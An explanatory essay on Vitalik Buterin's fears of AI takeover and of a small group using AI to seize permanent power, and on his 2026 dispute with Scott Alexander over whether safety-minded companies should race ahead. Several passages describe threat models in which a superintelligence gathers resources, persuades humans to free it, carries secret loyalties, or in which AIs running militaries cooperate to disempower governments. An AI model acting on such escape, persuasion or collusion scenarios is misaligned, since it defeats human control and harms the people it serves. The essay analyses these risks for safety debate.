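# Vitalik Buterin on AI, concentrated power and centralized plans for AI safety

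## Buterin's two fears and the safety plans he objects to

Vitalik Buterin is a Russian-Canadian programmer, born in 1994, who co-founded Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared database that many computers keep in agreement without any one owner. Since 2023 he has also written at length about artificial intelligence. He thinks advanced AI could escape human control and destroy humanity. He also thinks that many plans for preventing this would hand one government, company or small group a power that nobody could later take back. Both worries recur throughout his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, which pictures humanity with danger behind it and several roads ahead, some good and some bad.

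Decentralization was a practical problem for Buterin long before he wrote about AI. He proposed Ethereum in late 2013, when he was nineteen. The publisher of his essay collection *Proof of Stake* says Ethereum aimed to do for apps, organizations and society what Bitcoin did for currency, replacing government and corporate power with power shared among users. Running the network showed him that keeping power shared takes deliberate effort. Prysm, one of several programs that participants can use to run Ethereum, once had a share above 70%, enough for a fault in one team's code to affect most of the system. Its share later fell below 45%, which Buterin credits to "human intention and coordinated action", not the market.

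### Two ways to lose control

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. In a human takeover, a small group of people uses AI to gain control that others cannot undo. Either would leave the world with a single controller, meaning one government, company, coalition or AI system that can decide how everyone uses advanced AI. In a multipolar world, by contrast, several independent actors hold advanced AI and none can dominate the rest.

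Buterin fears an AI takeover because AI is a new type of mind that may overtake ours. He compares it to much rarer events than most new technologies, such as humans surpassing monkeys. People who dismiss the risk tend to compare it to the printing press, the telephone and contraception, which alarmed many people but turned out well. His argument also relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal would give a superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work) reason to gather resources and protect itself. The Earth contains resources, and humans could threaten the machine's safety. Giving it the goal of loving humanity wouldn't solve this, because nobody knows how to make that goal hold in an unexpected situation. Making an AI system reliably pursue what people intend or value is called the alignment problem. Buterin admits that the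 whole argument is speculative, but he takes it seriously because it has held up under more than a decade of scrutiny.

Besides extinction, Buterin fears that humans will become "pets" of superintelligent AIs, which is how he describes the humans in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. They live long and comfortable lives while AIs called Minds run everything important. When he asked people to name a fictional future with superintelligence that they would want to live in, most chose the Culture. He doubts that people could stay in command, as the crews do in Star Trek, because competing civilizations that let the machines decide would outperform those that insisted on human control. The machines might also persuade people to free them, much as an adult legally enslaved to an eight-year-old could probably persuade the child to sign a release.

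Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, found this plausible but too quick. Chess is very competitive and computers play it far better than people, yet humans still run the game and hold the world championship. The example shows that being outclassed need not mean being displaced. It is weaker as a forecast because chess organizers can keep machines out of the tournament, while rival states and companies have no organizer who can do the same.

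In 2023 Buterin put the probability of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at about 10%. When Rob Wiblin asked him again in a 2024 interview for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he said 8% or 9%, mainly because AI had advanced less in the year to March 2024 than in the year before. He suspected that the big jumps had come from the single insight that spending vastly more on training produces better models. He also suspected that nobody could repeat a leap of that kind.

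That reasoning has not held up well. Buterin gave 12% in an August 2025 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira. By November 2026, in *Contra Scott on SURA*, he was describing a field that had gone from chatbots to proving the Riemann hypothesis in two years.

All these figures fall in an awkward range. Wiblin remarked that a person would want to speed AI up if the risk were one in a thousand and would want drastic change if it were one in two, but that neither course is obviously right near 10%. Buterin agreed and compared the situation to COVID, which was bad enough to matter but too mild to unite everyone behind a response. The percentage measures only the danger from AI itself, so it isn't enough to judge a plan that makes an AI takeover less likely but a human takeover more likely.

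Buterin's fear of a human takeover is just as old in his writing. In his 2023 essay, he warned that AI could give a totalitarian regime enough surveillance and control to stay "locked in" forever, with nowhere distant left for opponents to regroup. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin thought the essay might be the only text to win approving reposts from both Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist whose manifesto for faster technology had prompted it, and AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, an account devoted to the risk of extinction. Buterin suggested this was because he had taken seriously both the case that AI will kill everyone and the case that it will produce a totalitarian world government, which is many other people's biggest fear.

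Buterin's answer to both fears is d/acc, which means speeding up defensive, decentralized technologies ahead of dangerous ones. The "d" stands for defence, decentralization, democracy or differential, and "acc" for acceleration. The programme includes vaccines and cleaner indoor air against pandemics, secure devices and cryptography against hackers, crowd-written fact-checks against falsehood, and infrastructure that keeps working in a war. The political idea is that people who can protect themselves have less need for a strong authority to protect them. Buterin credits Switzerland's loose federal government partly to its mountains, which make the country easier to defend. In the same essay, he conceded that none of this yet dealt with superintelligence. For that, he tentatively suggested brain-computer interfaces and other ways of merging people with machines.

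He has developed the position in five main texts:

- November 2023: *My techno-optimism*, which introduces d/acc.
- January 2025: *d/acc: one year later*, which adds liability rules and regulation.
- July 2025: *My response to AI 2027*, a reply to a scenario in which AI could take over within a few years.
- December 2025: *Balance of power*, on keeping large institutions in check.
- November 2026: *Contra Scott on SURA*, against the idea that safety-minded companies should race to stay ahead.

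According to Bitcoinist, a cryptocurrency news site, Buterin wrote in the January 2025 essay that superintelligence might arrive in as little as five years, and that "we can't just accelerate the good". He no longer thought building defences was enough without also slowing the dangerous technology.

### The plans and the reasons behind them

In 2023, Buterin objected that "far too many plans to save the world" give a small group extreme and opaque power and hope the group uses it wisely. A world government, a trusted laboratory that stays ahead, and a "pivotal act" all fit that description. Serious people have argued for each of them, or at least that safety may require it.

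The deepest argument for a world government comes from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn mostly white balls, which do good, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody knows how to uninvent a technology. As an example, he imagines that physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never use it, but a tiny minority would, and they would destroy cities.

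Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually produce a capability that will very probably devastate civilization unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that someone will always want to do the damage. He says safety in such a vulnerable world would require policing good enough to intercept almost anyone and global governance strong enough to bind every state. He does not recommend these measures all things considered, and he acknowledges that they could also serve a tyranny.

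Buterin shares much of this diagnosis. In 2023 he wrote that someone will eventually create a superintelligence unless a world government can detect and stop every small group working on its own chips. The plan he had in mind was MAGIC, a proposed multinational consortium that would have the sole right to develop the most advanced AI. He thought that such a body, if it succeeded, would naturally turn into a minimal world government, and that people did not trust any existing institution with the job. But he did not oppose all restrictions, and wondered whether a ban on extremely advanced AI research that applied to everyone might be more popular than licences for a few.

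Supporters of the trusted laboratory argue that companies and countries are racing to build superintelligence, and that if a careful company drops out, careless ones will build it anyway. They think the best achievable outcome is for the most careful builder to get there first, with enough of a lead to work on alignment.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger whom Buterin counts among his heroes, defends a version of this that he calls Plan C, but he does not rank it first. In a reply to Buterin quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies work out among themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, is scathing about much of Alexander's argument but agrees that Alexander supports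 the global pause. Buterin and Alexander therefore disagree about what to do if that pause doesn't happen.

A pivotal act is a drastic step that the first holder of a powerful AI takes to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued for such an act in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He reasoned that one laboratory's safe AI saves nobody if another laboratory builds an unsafe one soon afterwards, so the first laboratory must use its system, while few others have one, to do something large enough to end the danger. His usual example was burning all GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI. He meant it to show how much power the real act would need, not as an actual plan. In the version Buterin describes, the AI acts once, and humans afterwards remain in charge of a world that favours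 defence.

The appeal of such an extreme step depends on how bad the alternative is. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a MIRI statement that Yudkowsky co-wrote, holds that the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods is human extinction. Someone who believes that will accept a great deal of concentrated power to avoid it, while someone who shares Buterin's 12% estimate has more reason to ask how that power might be used next. The hope the statement offers is "a sufficiently aggressive policy response", which is a task for governments, not for one laboratory acting alone.

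Buterin also has doubts about the alternative that many critics of central control favor, a deliberately multipolar world where many companies and people develop many AIs. In 2023 he called this "polytheistic AI" and worried that it was inherently unstable, because the strongest AI might pull further ahead of the others.

### Two schools of thought about what comes next

Buterin's November 2026 essay takes its title from SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the proposal that companies or staff who think frontier AI is too dangerous should stop building it and say why publicly. Alexander had written against making this the main strategy. Before answering him, Buterin divides opinion about the future of AI into two schools and draws a complaint from each about how the leading companies behave.

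Buterin's objection to concentrated control of AI does not depend on superintelligence. On one view, AI will keep improving but will not yet replace everything humans do, so it will be a revolution only on the scale of the internet or industrialization. Buterin finds little comfort in this, because in the nineteenth century most of the world outside Europe suffered from having no industry when its opponents did. If AI matters that much to prosperity, the natural reaction is that all of humanity should share it, and that a small group in one country should not get to sort everyone else into first-class and second-class citizens.

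On the other view, an AI powerful enough to destroy the world may be less than three years away. Even if it never takes over, it will soon create problems in cybersecurity, physical security, politics and biosecurity that society needs much more time to prepare for. The natural reaction is to object to the race no matter who wins it, and to find it hard to believe that people who sincerely expect this are still building at full speed. Buterin asks whether they belong to "some kind of death cult".

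Together, the two complaints imply that a safety-minded company is hurrying towards the thing it fears if it is right about superintelligence, and has spent years gathering control over the next industrial revolution if it is wrong. But the complaint about racing is weaker if one company's decision to stop wouldn't slow the others down, and Plan C exists because its defenders doubt that it would. Buterin calls both reactions instincts and claims no more than medium confidence in anything he says about where AI is going.

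The remedies also conflict. Someone who expects an industrial revolution will want AI spread widely, for instance through open weights, which means publishing a model's trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run or modify it. Someone who expects a world-ending machine within three years will see that as giving more people access to something dangerous. Buterin is drawn to both views, and his proposals reflect this. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he wants open access to models and distributed defences, along with cryptographic checks and international oversight.

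## Why he distrusts a single controller of advanced AI

Buterin's case against a single controller rests mainly on four claims, though he doesn't set it out as a formal argument in any one place. Rulers have always needed many people's cooperation, and AI reduces that need. Nobody can pick in advance a person or institution that will stay good with so much power. The forces that used to limit how large institutions could grow are weakening. Control gained under these conditions could therefore be permanent.

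### Ruling with fewer people

In 2023 OpenAI served more than a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin feared that the same managerial technology would let a political elite of 500, or even a board of five, suppress a whole country. The elite could use surveillance to collect information and AI to interpret it, work that used to require a large secret police force.

Buterin also worries that robot armies would remove a check on dictators, who now have to give their orders to people who sometimes refuse. He credits such people with preventing nuclear wars, allowing the Berlin Wall to open and saving lives during the Holocaust. He imagines a dictator who gets drunk at ten in the evening, gets angry about insults on Twitter at eleven, and has robots invading a neighbouring country before midnight. Nielsen had largely missed this point before he read Buterin's essay. He accepts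 that even dictators have needed some consent to fight a long war, and that this need may disappear.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader version of the claim. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests reliably only because they needed human participation to thrive. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens prosper than one funded by taxes on their wages. In this account, people could lose their influence without anyone seizing power, even in a world with many competing powers, because organizations that keep humans involved lose out to those that don't. If this is right, preventing a single controller isn't enough to keep people in charge.

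In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) name three things that would make a deliberate seizure of power easier: an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access by a few people to the most useful capabilities.

The comparison with OpenAI is weaker than it looks. OpenAI's customers wanted the product, and people who resist are much harder to manage than willing customers. The 500 employees also relied on other companies' chips, data centres and electricity. The example therefore shows that a few people can serve a great many, but not that they can rule them against their will.

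AI could also strengthen citizens against their rulers. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) describes a good scenario in which citizens use AI agents to check politicians' statements against the evidence and their past statements. This takes time and expertise today, but cheap AI would let everyone do it. Page also describes a bad scenario that resembles Orwell's *1984*. The good scenario seems plausible where politicians still need votes, but it does little to answer the worry about a robot army, because exposing a ruler's lies achieves little once the ruler no longer depends on anyone's approval.

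### Choosing someone to trust

A defender of central control could accept all this and still argue that the power should go to someone trustworthy. OpenAI had tried something similar by giving a nonprofit board authority over the company, so that the board could overrule investors if the work became too dangerous. In November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to quit en masse, and Altman was back within days.

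Writing the same month, Buterin called the structure well-intentioned but "an abject failure". He said it gave power to an unaccountable board of, by his count, five people, who made key decisions based on secret information and refused to explain them until the staff threatened to leave. The board handled things so badly, he wrote, that employees in effect formed a union to side with a billionaire chief executive against it.

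The OpenAI crisis is an odd example of the danger of concentrated power, because the board couldn't enforce its decision. One could equally conclude that the board had too little power over Altman. It failed because OpenAI still needed its employees. If AI systems had been doing most of the company's research and programming, whoever controlled those systems could have ignored the threat of a mass resignation. The crisis is better evidence for Buterin's point about cooperation than for his point about trust.

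He has the same doubt about countries. In 2023, supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, were enthusiastic about military technology. Buterin could see the appeal while American weapons were helping to defend Ukraine. But he asked whether the position required being "an America maximalist", someone who bets everything on the American government's present and future morals and on the country's continued success. The bet on the future is harder to defend, because voters can replace a government they trust with one they shouldn't, and the new government would control the same military technology.

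Supporters of letting a safety-minded company lead the race reply that it doesn't have to be perfect, only better than whoever would otherwise win. There is also some evidence that powerful institutions can behave tolerably. Nielsen observes that Apple, Google and Microsoft know far more about him than the Stasi knew about East Germans, and he is puzzled that they aren't a lot worse. He is only partly convinced by the usual explanations, that they have no police and that customers can leave. But all three companies still have courts, regulators, rivals and employees to worry about, so their conduct is a poor guide to what anyone would do without those constraints.

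### Institutions that outgrow their limits

Buterin's December 2025 essay *Balance of power* is about large institutions in general. It describes three forces that people both need and fear: big government, big business and "big mob", meaning a crowd or movement that acts as one. Buterin wants each to stay strong enough to be useful but too weak to dominate the others.

Buterin worries that an institution's size now helps it grow even larger. With economies of scale, an institution that has twice its rival's resources can make more than twice the progress, so the gap grows every year. Two things have slowed this down, but both are weakening. Large organizations are hard to run because people inside them pull in different directions, but automation leaves fewer people to coordinate. Knowledge also leaks to competitors as workers change jobs and products get copied, but proprietary technology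 reduces this by letting customers use a product without being able to inspect or change it.

The 2023 essay applied a similar idea to government, citing the Chinese proverb "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". An emperor couldn't watch everywhere and had to delegate to local agents, who diluted his orders. Modern transport made distance matter less, which Buterin thinks partly explains the totalitarian empires of the 1940s, and AI could remove the limit on how much a ruler can watch. He admits that the old limits also did harm, because a distant emperor left local strongmen free to steal and oppress.

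*Balance of power* proposes two main remedies. The first is mandatory diffusion, which means rules that force technology to spread or to work with rivals' technology, such as the European Union's requirement that phones charge through a standard USB-C port. The second is adversarial interoperability, the writer Cory Doctorow's term for building something that works with a dominant company's product without that company's permission, such as third-party printer ink.

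Neither remedy would be easy to apply to frontier AI. A charging port is cheap to copy, but competing with a leading AI company also takes chips, data centres and electricity on a scale that few can afford. Mandatory diffusion would also require a government strong enough to impose it on the largest companies, so it would limit corporate power by relying on government power. Buterin can reply that he wants governments and companies to check each other, but that works only while they remain opponents.

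It's also not clear that the old limits have failed in AI so far. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, observed in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of each other and that their chatbots were fairly interchangeable, so knowledge was evidently still spreading. Cotra worries that this could change in an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Buterin's claim is therefore more a forecast about that period than a description of the market up to mid-2026.

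### Control that nobody can undo

Tyrannies have usually ended because an army changed sides, officials stopped obeying, or opponents regrouped somewhere the regime couldn't reach. A ruler with robot soldiers, automated officials and complete surveillance would have much less to fear from any of these. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* adds that people in power will probably try to entrench themselves, and that an AI advantage would help them do it, so the harm could last a very long time.

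Permanence takes more than that. A dictatorship in one country still has rivals abroad, so a permanent one would need to control all or nearly all of the world. Its AI systems would also have to keep obeying, because a ruler would gain nothing by replacing disloyal soldiers with misaligned AI. Cotra describes a possible future in which the AIs running the American and Chinese militaries, trained in broadly similar ways, cooperate to disempower both governments.

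Buterin fears both an AI takeover and a takeover by humans who control AI. A lasting human takeover is most plausible if alignment works, because only then can the rulers rely on their AI systems. Technical progress that makes an AI takeover less likely could therefore make a human takeover easier, unless something else limits what the owners can order their systems to do.

### Monopoly or a ten-year delay

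If central control of AI might be permanent, a delay looks less harmful by comparison. In November 2023 Buterin polled his followers on three social platforms, including Twitter and Warpcast. As he describes it, he asked whether they would rather see a technology too dangerous for everyone to use freely monopolized by one body or delayed by ten years. For AI, the options were a ten-year head start for one entity or a ten-year delay for everyone. The possible monopolists were a corporation, a government and a multinational body.

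Delay won in all nine combinations of three platforms and three monopolists, in seven of them by at least two to one. The result surprised Buterin, who thinks that delaying technology by even a decade does enormous harm. He concluded that people resist AI licensing schemes because they don't want anybody to monopolize something so powerful.

Each poll was small, and Nielsen pointed out a large selection effect. Many of Buterin's followers are interested in alternatives to state-run currency, so they unsurprisingly oppose central solutions. We can't infer what the general public thinks from these polls.

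Respondents also couldn't vote to leave the technology unrestricted, and nobody asked them who would enforce the delay. The polls make delay look like the alternative to central control, but a real delay might require some central control, because an authority that could stop every company and government from building advanced AI for ten years would need considerable power.

The people who answered preferred a ten-year wait to a monopoly on advanced AI, even when the monopolist was a multinational body. People who follow Buterin for his work in technology might have been expected to dislike such a wait more than most.

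### How likely is a human takeover?

A November 2026 post in the newsletter of Forethought, the research organization that also published *AI-Enabled Coups*, estimates the likelihood of the outcome Buterin fears. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future.

That figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that somebody solves the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. It combines one author's gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. The figure is a considered opinion that isn't based on any record of similar events.

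The 23% depends on two assumptions, so it isn't directly comparable to Buterin's 12% for a terrible outcome from AI. If there is an even chance that both assumptions hold, and we ignore human takeovers in every other case, the overall probability of a takeover would be 11.5%, almost the same as his 12%. Someone more optimistic about alignment would get a higher number. On these figures, supporters of a plan that lowers one risk by raising the other need to show that it lowers the first by more than it raises the second.

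Most of the estimated risk comes from political leaders. The two most likely routes are a dictatorship getting ahead of the democracies in AI and the elected leader of a democracy joining forces with a top AI company. Routes led only by company heads add up to about 8%. They rank lower in nonplus's estimate mainly because the company's own government could notice the threat growing and act against it.

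The government might not keep those means. Cotra argues that police, auditors and armies will increasingly need AI to protect people from other AI, much as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. A government that depends on one company's systems for defence would find it hard to shut that company down. The 8% also leaves out an alliance between a political leader and a company, in which the company's lead in AI is a large part of what makes the leader dangerous.

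The estimate supports Buterin's view that human takeover is a serious risk, but not all of his instincts about what to do. If the greatest danger includes an autocracy pulling ahead in AI, slowing down only the democracies could increase that danger.

### When dispersed power could be fatal

A single controller could still be the safer choice even if all four of Buterin's claims are true. In Bostrom's vulnerable world, giving more people power also gives more people a technology that could destroy civilization. Suppose each person with the technology has an independent one-in-a-million chance per year of using it this way. The yearly risk of disaster is about 0.1% if a thousand people have it, but disaster is almost certain within the year if ten million do. Anyone who believes numbers like these will accept a substantial risk of tyranny to keep the technology in few hands, especially if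 the arrangement is supposed to be temporary.

This is also Nielsen's main reservation about d/acc. He thinks humanity usually governs dangerous technology by reacting to it, as it did with the treaties that protected the ozone layer, and that worse threats bring stronger responses. But he fears "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilization and would be trivial to make once somebody knew how, leaving no time to react. D/acc seems very sensible to him if no such recipes exist, but if they do, he thinks the only sensible policy is probably never to learn them, and d/acc doesn't explain how to do that.

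Buterin's experience with Gitcoin Grants, a programme that funds projects around Ethereum, led him to conclude that responding to harm is much harder to decentralize than rewarding good work. The programme's matching formula let donors reward a project but gave them no way to object to one. After an argument over money going to Twitter influencers, Buterin proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, and lots of people hated the idea. Mob justice is the standard example of a decentralized response to harm going wrong, and even very democratic organizations often leave such decisions to a central board.

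That is a reason to think decentralization works only within a framework that allows intervention. Competing companies need courts and antitrust law, and Switzerland's cantons have a federal government above them. AI companies already sell access in roughly this way, letting most people who can pay use the models, with restrictions on matters such as weapons. Buterin doesn't oppose such frameworks in principle. He describes d/acc as a pragmatic philosophy related to libertarianism that accepts government intervention today to prevent a much worse loss of freedom later, at least where cultural pressure doesn't work.

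The best answer to the objection is to separate the power to forbid advanced AI from the power to use it. An inspectorate that can shut down a data centre, but has no advanced AI of its own, could prevent many disasters. It would find it hard to rule the world because it would still need human staff and the cooperation of governments that could turn against it. A consortium with the sole right to build superintelligence might need neither. Buterin's four claims count heavily against the consortium and much less against the inspectorate. His later idea of temporarily cutting the world's AI computing power is closer to the inspectorate.

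The distinction also shows the weakness in promises of temporary control. If the controller has the only advanced AI, it decides when the emergency is over, and nobody outside can force it to give up control.

Inspectors could find a data centre that draws as much power as a city, but if a method of mass destruction needed only a laptop, they would have to watch every home. That would require the surveillance that Buterin fears, and he has no good answer to this problem. His case against a single controller is strongest if mass destruction stays difficult and visible enough for authorities with narrower powers to stop it.

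## The dispute over letting safety-minded companies win the race

Scott Alexander's *Against SURA*, published on 31 October 2026, starts from the worry that narrow powers to stop dangerous AI are no use if nobody creates them in time. His Plan A is a global pause on AI development, ideally lasting decades. He thinks it is the best plan and that people should work for it, but that it probably won't happen. Plan C is what remains if there is no pause, and according to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander expects it to account for a large portion of humanity's chances.

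The main obstacle to Plan A may be political, not technical. In *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?*, Weinberg (2026), who had been sceptical that a pause could work, describes a report by a working group led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both at Berkeley. The group imagined world leaders who would prefer to pause if they could trust that others were pausing too or that cheating would soon be detected. It concluded that such leaders could sustain a pause for at least ten years. Factories would switch from chips that can train frontier models to chips that can only run approved ones, while countries gradually retired the old stock. But the group assumed that leaders would be willing to pause, and better chips won't make them willing.

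Alexander uses SURA as a label for several demands: companies that take alignment seriously must stop, their employees must resign even if they work on safety, and countries must restrict AI, all regardless of whether anyone else does the same. He says supporters have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

His central complaint is that some ways of promoting Plan A damage Plan C. Plan A requires an alarmed public, informed politicians and technology for checking that a pause is real. For Plan C to work, the leading companies must be full of people who care about alignment, but SURA asks those people to leave.

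Suppose, for illustration, that Plan A has a 20% chance of working, and that Plan C has a 25% chance if Plan A fails. The overall chance of success is then 40%. If SURA cut Plan C's chance to 10%, it would have to raise Plan A's to about 33% to keep the overall chance at 40%. Alexander thinks SURA would instead lower Plan A's chance, so in his view it would hurt both plans.

Mowshowitz agrees that humanity may well end up depending on Plan C, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that supporters of a pause face a trade-off, because he expects reasonable forms of SURA to help even Plan C on balance, though he admits that the direction of the effect is unclear.

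### Burning the lead

A company "burns its lead" when it stops making its AI more powerful and spends the time before its rivals catch up on making the AI safe. Suppose the careful companies are six months ahead of the careless ones when they reach the point where the next step would be dangerous. They can stop for almost six months, put their staff and computers to work on alignment, and still release first. That is enough time if the work takes four months. With only a two-month lead, they still wouldn't trust their system when a careless rival was about to overtake them.

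The best reason for a careful company to keep developing AI now, even if it intends to stop later, is that it can use its lead only once. If it stops today, well before the dangerous point, it uses the lead to study weaker systems and may have none left when dangerous ones arrive.

A lead also brings in money. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sides with Alexander because monitoring and delay are expensive, so a company needs some market power to afford them. If the leaders paused, he argues, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. That timeline weakens his case against a short pause, because a company that lost two months now would have years to make up the time. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.

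The plan looks much worse if the lead is tiny. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous author CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's behaviour that it means to race to build the most capable AI it can control, then use its lead to work on alignment. CA23 grants that this is one of very few fully laid-out plans for getting through the danger, but expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use. If so, Plan C has a serious problem whatever anyone decides about SURA, and a company that stops gives up much less than Alexander fears.

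Racing could also bring the dangerous point closer for everyone. Mowshowitz thinks that advancing AI's capabilities uses up time that people need. Suppose a careless company would reach that point in 36 months if the careful companies stayed out. If they raced, they would reach it in 24 months, and the careless company would reach it in 30 because it could copy their methods. The careful companies would gain six months to work on a nearly dangerous system, but the whole world would lose six months. That is worthwhile only if alignment research goes much better on the most powerful systems than on earlier ones.

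### Plan C and asymmetric weapons

Buterin published *Contra Scott on SURA* on 28 November. Much of it uses Alexander's older writing against him, especially *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons*, an essay from the 2010s about how to argue with political opponents. Alexander defined an asymmetric weapon there as one that is stronger in the hands of the good side than the bad side. Logical debate is asymmetric because, in good conditions, people who are right can produce better evidence. Violence is symmetric because a punch hurts as much whoever throws it. Alexander wrote that people who rely on symmetric weapons can at best hope "to win by coincidence".

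Buterin says Plan C is the exact opposite of these ideals. A lead in AI gives a good company and a bad one the same power. Racing may even favour the bad one, which can save time by skipping safety tests. SURA does better by this standard, but not perfectly. Giving up a well-paid job to warn the public shows that someone is sincere, but not that they're right. Raising awareness can also mean emotional persuasion, which Alexander counted as symmetric too.

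The moral rule behind this is to treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Buterin connects it to the Golden Rule and to Kant's categorical imperative. He thinks it matters most when both sides of a conflict are sincere. His example is the Bitcoin block size war, a dispute over how much data each block of Bitcoin's ledger should hold. He quotes a Chinese podcast that describes such conflicts as tragedies in which two right things collide and one must die. If most conflicts are like this, a group that forces its idea of justice on everyone else is hard to distinguish from a selfish one.

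Plan C does badly on this test because any company can decide it is the responsible one and so should be first. But the test doesn't clearly favour SURA. "Stop if the others will stop too" would also have good results if everyone followed it, and Alexander could happily accept it. However, every company could sincerely agree to it and keep racing while waiting for another to stop first.

Buterin blames a shift in the Bay Area's AI circles from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. Roughly, large-coalition thinkers look for rules that people with very different values could accept, while small-coalition thinkers ask which trusted group should win. EconoTimes reports that he contrasts today's arguments over which companies, countries or elites should control AI with an earlier enthusiasm for open-source software and internet protocols that anyone could use without permission.

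This diagnosis fits Alexander poorly, since his first choice is a pause that includes every government, which is about as large a coalition as possible. It may not fit his circle either. According to Mowshowitz, one of Alexander's complaints is that rationalists and effective altruists, the communities most associated with AI safety in the Bay Area, have formed a consensus in favour of SURA. If they have, small-coalition thinking is more characteristic of the companies than of the intellectual scene around them.

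### Is it the same as a race for dominance?

Buterin compares Alexander's post with a tweet from an American technology entrepreneur. He finds the tweet openly domineering and jingoistic, and Alexander's tone thoughtful and humane. But he says the two plans are "functionally" almost identical, because both are based on the idea that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it first.

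In his summary of Plan C, the careful companies widen their lead as much as they can, agree to pause together at the critical point, and put all their effort into making one AI safe, which they release just before the others catch up. The summary is roughly right, but it makes the fallback sound like the whole strategy. Alexander would gladly give up the race for a mutual pause, while someone who wants national dominance has good reason to refuse one when ahead. Alexander also wants the leader to use up its lead on safety work, whereas a nationalist would want to keep that lead.

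Buterin's argument about how Plan C looks to outsiders is stronger. Until the pause begins, a company following the plan buys chips, hires researchers and trains bigger models, just as a company seeking dominance would. Rivals in San Francisco and the Chinese government can't tell which company intends to stop, so they will probably respond to either one by speeding up.

The end of the plan matters even more than the race. Releasing an aligned AI doesn't prevent a careless company from releasing a misaligned one a few weeks later. Perhaps the aligned AI could help everyone defend themselves, which is what Buterin hopes for from d/acc. Otherwise it would have to stop the rivals, which would make its owner the single controller he fears. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he described a Plan C in which the leaders push for a worldwide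 halt and distribute the gains later. CA23 predicts that Anthropic's strategy will end with a gamble on a pivotal act. A voluntary pause among a few companies is much less alarming than either, but it leaves open what happens next.

The Forethought newsletter estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up in control if alignment works, which gives a rough idea of how much the fear of a human takeover should count against Plan C. Counting 23% of Plan C's successes as failures in the earlier example would lower SURA's break-even point from 33% to about 30%. This weakens the case for Plan C but doesn't defeat it on its own. Defeating it would take a much higher chance of human takeover, or a belief that permanent rule by a few is about as bad as extinction and that Plan C makes it especially likely.

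### What Plan C needs to go right

EconoTimes reports that Buterin thinks Plan C depends on three uncertain premises: that people can align a powerful system, that they can separate its capabilities from its safety properties, and that the leading company will keep control during a high-pressure race.

Plan C makes the difference only if alignment is hard enough to need the extra time a company's lead provides, but easy enough to solve in that time. A solution that takes five years doesn't help a company with a five-month lead, and one that takes a week would hardly require a lead. Mowshowitz is unsure whether alignment under Plan C is close to hopeless, or difficult but very doable.

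The company is supposed to work on safety while holding back capability, but the same research often advances both. Training models on human feedback began largely as a way of making them do what people wanted, and it also helped turn them into popular products. If the most useful safety research keeps making the system more powerful, the danger will grow even during the company's own pause. The company will also struggle to share safety methods with rivals without helping them catch up.

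Keeping control under pressure depends partly on whether the company keeps its word. It would have to stop just when its AI was most valuable, and investors, customers and its own government might all want it to continue. Managers could always say that the dangerous point was still one model away. According to EconoTimes's second report on the essay, Buterin asks directly whether safety commitments would survive intense competition, and whether rivals could still cooperate once one had pulled ahead.

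If the three premises were independent and each had a 63% chance of holding, all three would hold about 25% of the time. That's a poor basis for a first choice, but it is less damaging to a fallback, because Alexander can reply that a 25% chance is much better than none if the global pause has already failed.

His plan works less well if a second company also thinks it is the safe one. Suppose companies A and B are both at least six months ahead of careless company C, and A is one month ahead of B. If A and B trust each other, both can stop and spend nearly six months on alignment. If A thinks B is reckless, it can stop for only a month before B overtakes it. B thinks the same about A, so it uses that month to catch up. Their mutual suspicion cuts the time for alignment from nearly six months to one, even though both companies want to be safe.

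In EconoTimes' summary of Buterin's version of this problem, laboratories that all claim to protect the public would come to see each other's faster development or weaker safeguards as threats. The pressure to stay ahead would encourage secrecy and an ever narrower view of who can be trusted. Secrecy would make it harder for one laboratory to find out whether another was really careful.

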